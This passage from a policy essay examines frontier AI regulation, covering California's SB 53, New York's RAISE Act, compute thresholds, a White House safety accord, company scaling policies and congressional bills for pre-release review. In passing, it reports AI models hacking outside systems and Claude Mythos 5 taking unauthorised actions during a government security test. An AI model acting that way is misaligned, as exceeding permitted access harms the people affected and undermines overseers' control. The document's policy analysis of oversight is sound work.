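A reporting rule is most useful if it covers near misses, so that people can learn from them before somebody dies. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, told Mission Local that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, an earlier Wiener bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener has a point about reporting, because SB 1047 would have covered some autonomous misbehaviour that merely raised the risk of a critical harm. Its liability rules would have made less difference, because they concerned mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and this incident did little damage.

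Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma for legislators, who may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. The law lets companies design their own precautions and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. This plan is reasonable if the evidence arrives in time. It is weaker if California learns of the most informative accidents from the news, and Singer and colleagues themselves want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

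### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than California's SB 53. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text into line with SB 53.

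Two remaining differences could matter for oversight. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days, and the state is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience with continuing supervision of large companies. The amendments removed the only provision that could have delayed a release.

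### How the penalties compare with revenue

A fine of 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days of revenue for a company of any size. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion, which implies annual revenue above €300 billion. At that rate, Alphabet takes in a million dollars, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, in less than two minutes. A hundred maximum penalties would cost it about three hours of revenue. For the smallest company subject to California's heavier duties, one maximum penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue, or 17 hours of revenue.

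The maximum European fine, 3% of a year's revenue, can exceed the cost of delaying a model, but a company that thinks the fine is unlikely may still save money by not waiting. Suppose a company delays a release by ninety days and loses a tenth of its revenue during that time. The delay costs about 2.5% of a year's revenue, slightly less than the maximum fine. If the company sees a one in five chance of receiving that fine for not waiting, the expected cost is only 0.6% of a year's revenue, so releasing the model immediately is cheaper.

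The fines also do not depend on how fast a company develops its models. A company that tests them, writes the reports and fixes the problems the regulator finds can go as fast as it likes. In the previous section's payoff table, a penalty changed the result because it applied to the decision to race, which no existing law penalizes.

### Whether anyone has slowed down

European law has delayed AI products. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but didn't launch it in the EU until July, after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. Meta postponed the EU launch of its AI assistant in 2024 at the same regulator's request and released it there in March 2025, about a year and a half after the American launch. Both cases arose under privacy law, not the AI Act. They delayed European access to the products but not the development of the technology,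 since both companies kept improving their models in the meantime.

Development does not appear to have slowed in 2026 either. SB 53 was in force all year and the AI Office could impose fines from August, yet the top scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose above their trend in the autumn. Nobody can observe how fast the companies would have gone without these laws, so a delay of a few days for extra tests or legal review could easily go unnoticed, though a delay of months would be harder to miss. The one clear delay at the frontier, Anthropic's six-week wait before pretraining its next model, was the company's own decision.

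The laws could still affect speed later through the information they produce. Customers, insurers and courts can hold a company to what it says in a public risk report, and a series of alarming incident reports could lead legislators to impose a real limit. Both effects depend on the laws covering the right models, which has become doubtful.

### Compute thresholds

Legislators chose training compute because it is one of the few things about a model that a company can estimate in advance. A common approximation multiplies three numbers: six, the number of parameters, and the number of text fragments (tokens) in the training data. The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter to predict the next token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold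 and below the Californian one. With the same data, a model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10^26. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those.)

For several years, more training compute reliably produced more capable models, so compute was a fair but indirect measure of danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend using it as a first filter to identify models for closer study, then testing those models to decide what precautions they need. They also expected regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures.

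A fixed compute threshold covers too many models as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Most of them will be well behind the frontier by then, and a small regulator could spend much of its time on them. A threshold that moves with the largest training run so far would keep the number of covered models steadier, but a developer might not know in advance whether its model will be covered.

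The same threshold can also miss frontier models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024. It was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, but it beat many larger models at mathematics and coding because it was one of the first reasoning models. Such models also improve when they get more computing time for each task, which does not count as training. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute, shows that raising the limit on this computing time changes which tasks AI agents can solve.

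Measuring training compute has also become harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the compute that an older model used to write training data for a new one, or the compute used in a failed run that had to be restarted. SB 53 partly addresses this by including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, but it does not mention compute used to generate training data with another model. A company could therefore use a lot of compute to train a large internal model, train a smaller one on its outputs, and report only the compute used to train the smaller model.

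### What Kaplan's disclosure means for SB 53

These gaps already affect the frontier. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so those models stay below the threshold even under California's broader way of counting compute.

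Anthropic may still be covered by SB 53. A commenter on that post points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have exceeded the threshold, and one such model is enough to make the company a frontier developer. But many of the duties apply model by model. Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report for a Claude model below the threshold, and the law only encourages it to report incidents involving one. Anthropic may do both anyway, but a less willing company could skip both, even for a model near the top of the rankings.

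The European threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's, so it still covers models that used somewhat less than 10^26 FLOP. The European Commission can also add a model that falls below its threshold, while California's legislature would have to change the definition to do so.

Kaplan also says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. Such errors make it harder for outsiders to check who is covered by California's law. The California Department of Technology must consider this ability to check, among other criteria, when it reviews the law's definitions. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. It could propose a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and keep the revenue test for the heavier duties, which would cover most of the models now left out without burdening many small companies.

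### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and base coverage on the size of the company, measured, for example, by its annual spending on AI research or computing. A company above the threshold would have duties for all its frontier work, whichever model it used. A Michigan bill takes this approach. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill would apply to a company that spent at least $100 million over the past year and had put at least $5 million into one model.

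Regulating companies rather than individual models suits the present risks better. A company stays covered by the law even if it adopts a more efficient training method or trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Supervisors could also examine matters that aren't specific to one model, such as how the company protects its research secrets or whether insiders could sabotage its safety systems. If AI is speeding up AI research, supervisors should oversee a process that involves many models, most of which the public will never see.

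But money is a proxy too. Under SB 53's revenue test, a laboratory with billions from investors but nothing to sell would escape the heavier duties. A spending test would cover that laboratory, but might also cover a carmaker that spends heavily on driving software. Legislators could count only spending on general-purpose AI, but they would then have to define general-purpose AI and audit the accounts. Neither test would cover a small group that modifies a powerful open-weight model for little money. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules about models and uses still have a role. The strongest version of their proposal would probably use spending to decide which companies to supervise, and tests of particular models to decide what precautions each model needs.

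### Emergency powers

California's government does not think its present powers are enough. In November 2026 it published recommendations for new ones, including authority to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and to cap recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are still proposals, so for now an emergency order to slow down would have to come from the federal government, under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

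The existing law usually proposed for slowing AI development is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president put defence contracts ahead of other orders and allocate materials, services and facilities as national defence requires. The case for using it depends on the word "facilities", which could include data centres. If the president can assign computing capacity to defence work, less remains for training commercial models. There is some precedent for this, because officials limited non-defence uses of steel, copper and aluminium during the Korean War.

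However, the Act exists to secure supplies that the country needs, and a government that used it to slow AI development would be restricting supply instead. The president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. An order whose real purpose was to prevent an accident would fit those findings badly. Courts have also become reluctant to find sweeping economic powers in old or general wording, and Congress has to renew most of the Act's powers periodically.

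Lawyers already disagreed about a much milder use of the Defense Production Act. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on the Act to make companies report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government. Supporters pointed to its provisions for gathering information about industry, and critics replied that Congress had meant surveys of defence suppliers, not ongoing supervision of a new technology. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before any court had settled the question.

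Other powers fit even less well. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires a threat that comes largely from abroad and covers property in which foreigners have an interest, so it does not easily apply to an American company training a model in the United States. Export controls can stop a company from sending chips or model parameters overseas, but they don't limit domestic training. A president who acted without a statute would be in the position of Harry Truman, who seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War and was found by the Supreme Court to have had no authority to do so.

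A company that challenged an order to stop training could also argue that the government owed it compensation, or that the order restricted speech, since some courts have treated computer code as protected expression. The government would have its best chance of winning if the order were short-term, specific, and issued in response to an actual attack or a model out of control. A general limit on the pace of research, lasting a year or more, would be much harder to defend without a new law.

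## Voluntary commitments and the White House accord

Congress has passed no such law. President Trump opposes new federal legislation on AI safety, and the government relies mainly on promises from the companies. The most prominent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.)

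### What the accord asks for

The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and xAI, which is part of Musk's SpaceX. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers are not among them. The text fills one page, plus a page of signatures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

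1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
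4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer applies during training, so it covers agents that misbehave before release. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The fourth layer, a board committee that hears directly from safety staff, could make such warnings harder to ignore if its members are willing to overrule the chief executive.

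The accord's audit is a limited check. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do, so lax controls would pass if they worked as designed. The accord sets no common level of acceptable risk and gives outsiders no right to read the auditor's findings.

A company that breaks the accord faces no stated consequence. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. Under general law, a company that falsely told customers or shareholders it had complied could still face a claim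 for misleading them, but one that openly dropped out probably would not.

The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI. It contains no waiting period, no cap on training and no level of capability at which a company must stop. The duty to fix problems could cause delays, but a company may keep training while it works on the fix.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House added some on 3 December after its AI task force met the companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a first meeting of its board committee to review compliance. These deadlines are also voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor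 model safety'* that none applies to the auditors' work. A company could hire an auditor in December and receive its first findings a year later.

The January deadline is four months after the signing. That is quick for a new system of corporate oversight, but at the recent rate of progress, the best models gain almost five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in that time, more than the gap between close rivals.

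### Federal testing before release

The government also tests some models before their public release. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, made voluntary agreements with several leading developers for early access to their models, according to the consulting firm EY. Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary review for "covered frontier models", PPC Land reports. By August, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were taking part in a framework that provides for testing up to 30 days before release.

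The review gives officials early warning of what a model can do, and gives developers a chance to fix what the testers find. But the order does not let officials require a company to submit a model or block a release after a bad result. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the order but told CGTN (2026) that voluntary frameworks are not enough and that the government needs the power to block systems that threaten national security.

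Frontier models gain about one point on the capabilities index in thirty days. Thirty days of testing by officials slows development by less than that, because the developer can use the finished model internally and train the next one in the meantime.

In June, good test results did not protect an AI model from government restrictions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the White House used national security authority to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, according to The Next Web. The ban also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the company suspended the models. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), in The Irish Times, cites people close to the matter who said government agencies had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch only days before. On the day of the ban, the chief executive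 of Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had discussed concerns about frontier models with officials.

The government was able to interrupt access to a model very quickly, but it acted outside its own testing scheme. That gives companies less reason to volunteer for it, since cooperation does not protect them from a sudden ban. The government also did not require Anthropic to stop developing models.

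### The companies' own safety frameworks

The most detailed promises are in documents the companies wrote for themselves. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Broadly, each company promises that if tests show a model has a certain dangerous capability, it will put certain safeguards in place before going further.

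OpenAI's version of April 2025, for example, has two levels. A model reaches "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. At "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development and must halt further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be adequate, which on paper limits its pace. Google DeepMind's version of September 2025 extends its safety reviews to some large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

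All three companies have also written in some allowance for what their rivals do:

- **OpenAI** wrote in April 2025 that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It must first confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.
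- **Google DeepMind** wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".
- **Anthropic** wrote in its 2024 policy that if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Version 3, of February 2026, instead separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and ties its promise to delay development to conditions such as having a significant lead.

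The companies have a serious argument for these clauses. If a dangerous capability is already available from a careless developer, a careful one that holds back protects few people and loses influence. OpenAI's conditions are also much stricter than Google DeepMind's sentence. But the clauses require each company to judge its own change separately, and that process can go wrong when several companies are competing closely.

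Suppose three companies, A, B and C, compete closely and have strong safeguards, and the yearly chance of a severe AI-assisted attack is 1%. The numbers are invented, and the clauses resemble OpenAI's.

1. A fourth company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. The chance of an attack rises to 5%.
2. A confirms this and drops its most expensive safeguards, while staying slightly stricter than the fourth company. This adds half a percentage point. A considers that small beside the existing 5% and announces the change.
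3. B now has two rivals with weaker safeguards than its own. It makes the same calculation and adds another half point.
4. C follows, and the chance reaches 6.5%.

Each company can argue that it met its conditions, but together they raised the risk by 1.5 percentage points, more than the original 1%. If the fourth company then repairs its model and removes the 4 points it added, the risk falls only to 2.5%. OpenAI's conditions for relaxing its safeguards do not require it to restore them afterwards.

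Close competition makes this more likely. If the nearest rival is a year behind, the leader's safeguards protect people for a year before anyone can trigger the clause. If three rivals are a month behind, any of them can trigger it within weeks, perhaps before the leader has finished building the safeguards. A company that expects this has less reason to start building an expensive safeguard.

The same clauses could also deter a company from cutting safety first. In the earlier payoff table, a company gets 64 if it races alone, 50 if both pace and 32 if both race. Suppose A races and B follows after a fraction *f* of the contest. Averaged over time, A's payoff is roughly 64*f* + 32(1 − *f*), which exceeds 50 only if *f* is above about 56%. If B would notice and respond sooner, A does better by pacing. But the threat works only if other companies can see what a company is doing and that company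 cares how they respond. A developer that never planned to add safeguards will trigger the clauses anyway.

California's SB 53 doesn't remove this problem, because a company that uses an exception in its framework is still following it.

### What Anthropic has done alone

Amodei announced several unilateral steps in his November 2026 essay, and described them as experiments, not permanent commitments. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists them:

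- For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security teams can use it at once.
- Anthropic will use the six-week delay in pretraining its next model to protect model parameters better against theft and to improve alignment.
- Dozens of technical staff have already moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following, including several senior leads.
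- The company has put its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters, and has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.
- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse, improve.

Anthropic could extend its six-week pretraining delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But other work can continue during the delay, including reinforcement learning on existing models.

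The 14-day wait delays progress by much less than 14 days, because researchers can still use the previous model. If the new model would speed up research by 20%, the wait would set research back about 2.3 days. If it would double the speed, the setback would be 7 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability, in which case six waits would add at most 84 days.

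That criticism is fair if the wait stays at 14 days. But a 14-day trial could still show whether a company can enforce such a rule on its own researchers, which Congress would want to know before imposing a wait of 60 to 90 days. The staff transfers may slow Anthropic more, since experienced researchers are scarce. The release pause costs revenue but does not necessarily slow internal work. If the pause lasts, outsiders will also know less about how capable Anthropic's newest models are.

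Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, and Parekh puts the rise at about 8% in early trading. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors don't punish delays, because they may have thought this one too short to matter.

OpenAI paused first, halting some training for two weeks in August. Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had then disclosed a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models, after incidents that included unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during a British government security test. Close rivals therefore sometimes pause training without a law requiring it. But these pauses were short and followed specific incidents, which makes them easier to justify to staff and investors than a pause over a danger nobody has yet seen.

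### The case for and against voluntary action

Voluntary action is faster than legislation. The companies signed the accord 17 days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, while New York's RAISE Act takes effect about a year after the governor's signature. Voluntary commitments are also easier to update as the technology changes, since a company can correct an outdated safety test in a week. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological advances had already "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative ideas in an earlier report by the House's AI task force.

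Voluntary commitments can also make laws easier to pass. When several companies already follow a practice, legislators know that it is feasible, and the companies have less reason to fight a rule that requires it. California, for example, required large developers to publish safety frameworks, which the leading companies had first written voluntarily. The accord leaves open that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves questions unanswered.

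However, a promise without a penalty is weakest when keeping it becomes expensive. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes does not. Even a company with a perfect record could not give its rivals much assurance, because it could change its mind after they had slowed down.

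Companies also choose which promises to make. Six accepted auditors and board committees, which slow development little, while Anthropic announced its waiting period alone. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI responded by echoing the call for guardrails. That is a much smaller sacrifice than a matching delay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all and notes that the executive proposing the rules runs the company winning the race.

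Voluntary commitments might delay a law. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", and a government that believes this has little reason to ask Congress for more. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used the same phrase. Amodei now wants a federal law that lets the government or licensed third parties block both the release of a model and its training.

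## Proposals for government approval before release

Under pre-release approval, a company may not release a model until a public body has reviewed or cleared it. Aircraft makers and drug companies already work under such rules. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes an approach to AI patterned on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs. He had earlier favoured transparency laws because in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so early rules could have missed the real ones. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough to justify binding rules.

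The first detailed plan of this kind for frontier AI was *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023). It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what companies are building, and ways to enforce the standards. The strongest enforcement measure was requiring a licence to release a frontier model, and perhaps to train one. The paper's reasons were that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and that nobody can recall a model once copies have spread.

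### How approval works

Lawmakers first have to decide whether to define the models that need review by compute, money or capability. In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a bill that uses capability. It covers any model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that somebody could modify to do so (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). This definition follows the danger more closely than a compute threshold, but a company may have to test a model before it knows whether the law applies.

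The company then submits material, which can range from a written report to the model's parameters. With the parameters, testers can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards to see what it can do. Sharing the parameters also creates another copy that somebody could steal. The testers can be civil servants, government-licensed private organisations, or evaluators that the company hires. Companies that choose their own evaluators may pick the most lenient ones.

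The standard of proof determines whether a government can block a model when test results are inconclusive. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 200 new models are dangerous, and that testers flag 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. They flag 8 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, and miss 2 dangerous ones. If a flag is enough to block a release, 19 of the 27 blocks are mistakes. If the government must instead show that a model is more likely dangerous than not, a flag alone is not enough, because only about 30% of flagged models are dangerous. All 10 dangerous models are then released. The choice of standard depends on whether blocking 8 dangerous models is worth needlessly delaying 19 safe ones. When the risks are catastrophic, this favours a standard of proof well below "more likely than not".

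A deadline protects companies from a slow agency, but the law must specify what happens when the deadline passes. Warner's July bill would have given the National Security Agency 21 days to test a model. The law firm King & Spalding points out in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* that a developer could have released the model even if the agency had not finished, and that the bill had no process for settling disagreements over the results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds the same weakness in another plan for mandatory testing. Under that plan, the evaluator cannot block a release and developers may go ahead if the tests run late, so the rule's strength depends on the agency's staffing.

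The staffing problem looks manageable while the number of companies is small. If five developers each release a model every 90 days, the agency receives about 20 models a year. If each review takes 45 days, the agency has two or three reviews under way at any time.

Finally, a company needs a way to appeal. The law can let the agency block a model and leave the company to sue, or it can require the agency to go to court first. In the second case, the model stays on the market while the case is pending unless a judge orders otherwise.

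### The bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the oldest current bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar companies from releasing an advanced model unless they take part. Companies would have to hand over the model's code, training data and parameters on request. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

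But the bill sets no standard that a model must meet before release. The department would send the company a report on the risks it found, and the company could release the model even if the report was alarming. Within 360 days, the department would also have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any licensing requirements, so the bill is better seen as a step towards requiring approval. The release ban covers only access "outside the custody of the developer", so it doesn't restrict internal use. The bill is still in committee, and its sponsors pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

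Warner's newer bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the board could set enforceable technical standards and would get access to new models at least 45 days before release, and developers would need safety plans. The article describes no explicit power to block a release after bad test results, although enforceable standards could have a similar effect.

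On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected. He thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and wanted a role for "independent judges". Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill, as Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

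Cruz has been negotiating a different bill with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would let the government block releases, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A company could challenge a block in federal court. The draft would also impose a duty of care, requiring companies to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions.

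The negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests and had published no text by mid-September. Two weeks later the talks were at a standstill, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Bills that fail to pass expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats then take control of both chambers, and their Senate leader's office has called AI a top priority. They will still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Congress can override a presidential veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In interviews for *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Steven Cohen of Columbia University predicted that the administration would veto anything Congress passed,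 while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans had seen the consequences of inaction and might cooperate.

### Anthropic's framework and the five principles

Anthropic (2026) published its own plan, the Advanced AI Framework, in June. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The EU uses the same compute threshold.

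These developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. An independent evaluator would read the company's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and publish a review. An agency could then act on any of four grounds:

- The company has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
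- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the company fixes the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use. But companies would not need the agency's permission before releasing a model, so the plan is closer to a driving licence, which the state can suspend after a violation, than to drug approval. It also copies California's definition of a critical safety incident, including the gap that let the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident go unreported.

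Amodei's November essay goes further. He proposes five principles for a federal law, which Stanton describes in detail:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or organisations they license test every frontier model. The government can block releases, and also training and internal use, through a defined administrative process.
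3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent assessors get roughly the same access as employees.
4. **Speed limits on AI-led research.** These would prevent full recursive self-improvement, for example through a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to improve later ones.
5. **Pacing.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle changes Anthropic's position on approval. In June, the proposed power to block covered only deployment, and five months later it also covered training. This is a step toward the controls Amodei described in June, when he wrote that AI might one day, perhaps soon, need controls more like those on nuclear materials than those on aircraft.

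A coalition of 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, also wants models to be examined more before companies use them internally. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories ask that the government write the safety standards, because companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules". Anthropic's framework leaves more of that work to the companies, which would write their own safety frameworks and hire their own evaluators.

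| Proposal | Power to block | Status in December 2026 | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Only if the company refuses to take part in testing | In committee | No clause displaces them |
| Warner's September bill | Enforceable standards, no explicit veto reported | Blocked on 29 September | Apparently kept |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft | Yes, subject to court challenge | Talks stalled in September | Overridden |
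| Anthropic's June framework | Yes, on four listed grounds | Company proposal | Kept unless federal law is at least as strong |
| Amodei's five principles | Yes, including training and internal use | Outline only | Not among the five |

### What would happen to state laws

Preemption (the last column), in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter, is one of the main obstacles to a deal. Cruz objected to Warner's bill partly because he wants federal standards to address the "patchwork" of state laws. The case for a single rule is fairly strong for testing, because a company can't sensibly train a different model for each state, and state officials can't easily run tests that depend on classified information about weapons.

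Preemption could also weaken oversight. Warner's bill would give companies 30 days to report an ordinary safety incident, while California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours. If that bill displaced the state laws, most reports would arrive later than they do now. In its letter, the coalition therefore asks for a federal minimum that states may exceed. Anthropic accepts preemption only if the federal law is at least as strong as its own framework, and only for the functions Congress has expressly taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risks.

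A House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, Roll Call (2026) reported in June. A later bill by the same pair turns part of that draft into legislative text and would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. At 14 points a year, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by 42 points in three years, about twice the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If Congress suspended the state laws immediately and the federal agency took a year to hire its testers, there would be little enforcement during that year.

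### What a 45-day review does to the pace

Suppose a company finishes a better model every 90 days and releases each one immediately. A new law then requires a 45-day review before each release, and the company keeps working on the next model during the review.

| Model | Finished | Released without review | Released with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 45 |
| Second | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 135 |
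| Third | Day 180 | Day 180 | Day 225 |
| Fourth | Day 270 | Day 270 | Day 315 |

A 45-day review would push back every release by that long, but there would still be 90 days between releases. In the first year, the best public score would rise by about 12 points instead of 14. After that it would rise by 14 points a year again, staying about 1.7 points below where it would have been without the review. Some companies already give the government up to 30 days of access before release, so the review might delay their releases by only about 15 days.

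One way the review could slow development itself is by reducing revenue. If each new model raises a company's income by 10%, every 45-day wait costs it about 1.2% of a year's revenue, or about 5% with four releases a year. The loss would be larger if customers moved to a rival the law didn't cover. But during the wait, the company could do research on some of the chips it had set aside for running finished models for customers, which would speed development up slightly.

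Failed reviews would slow progress more. Suppose one model in five fails, and the staff who would otherwise build the next model spend 60 days repairing it. That adds an average of 12 days to each 90-day cycle and reduces progress from 14 points a year to about 12.4. A company with enough staff to do both jobs at once would lose less time. A flaw that dates from pretraining could take far longer to fix, because the company might have to train the model again.

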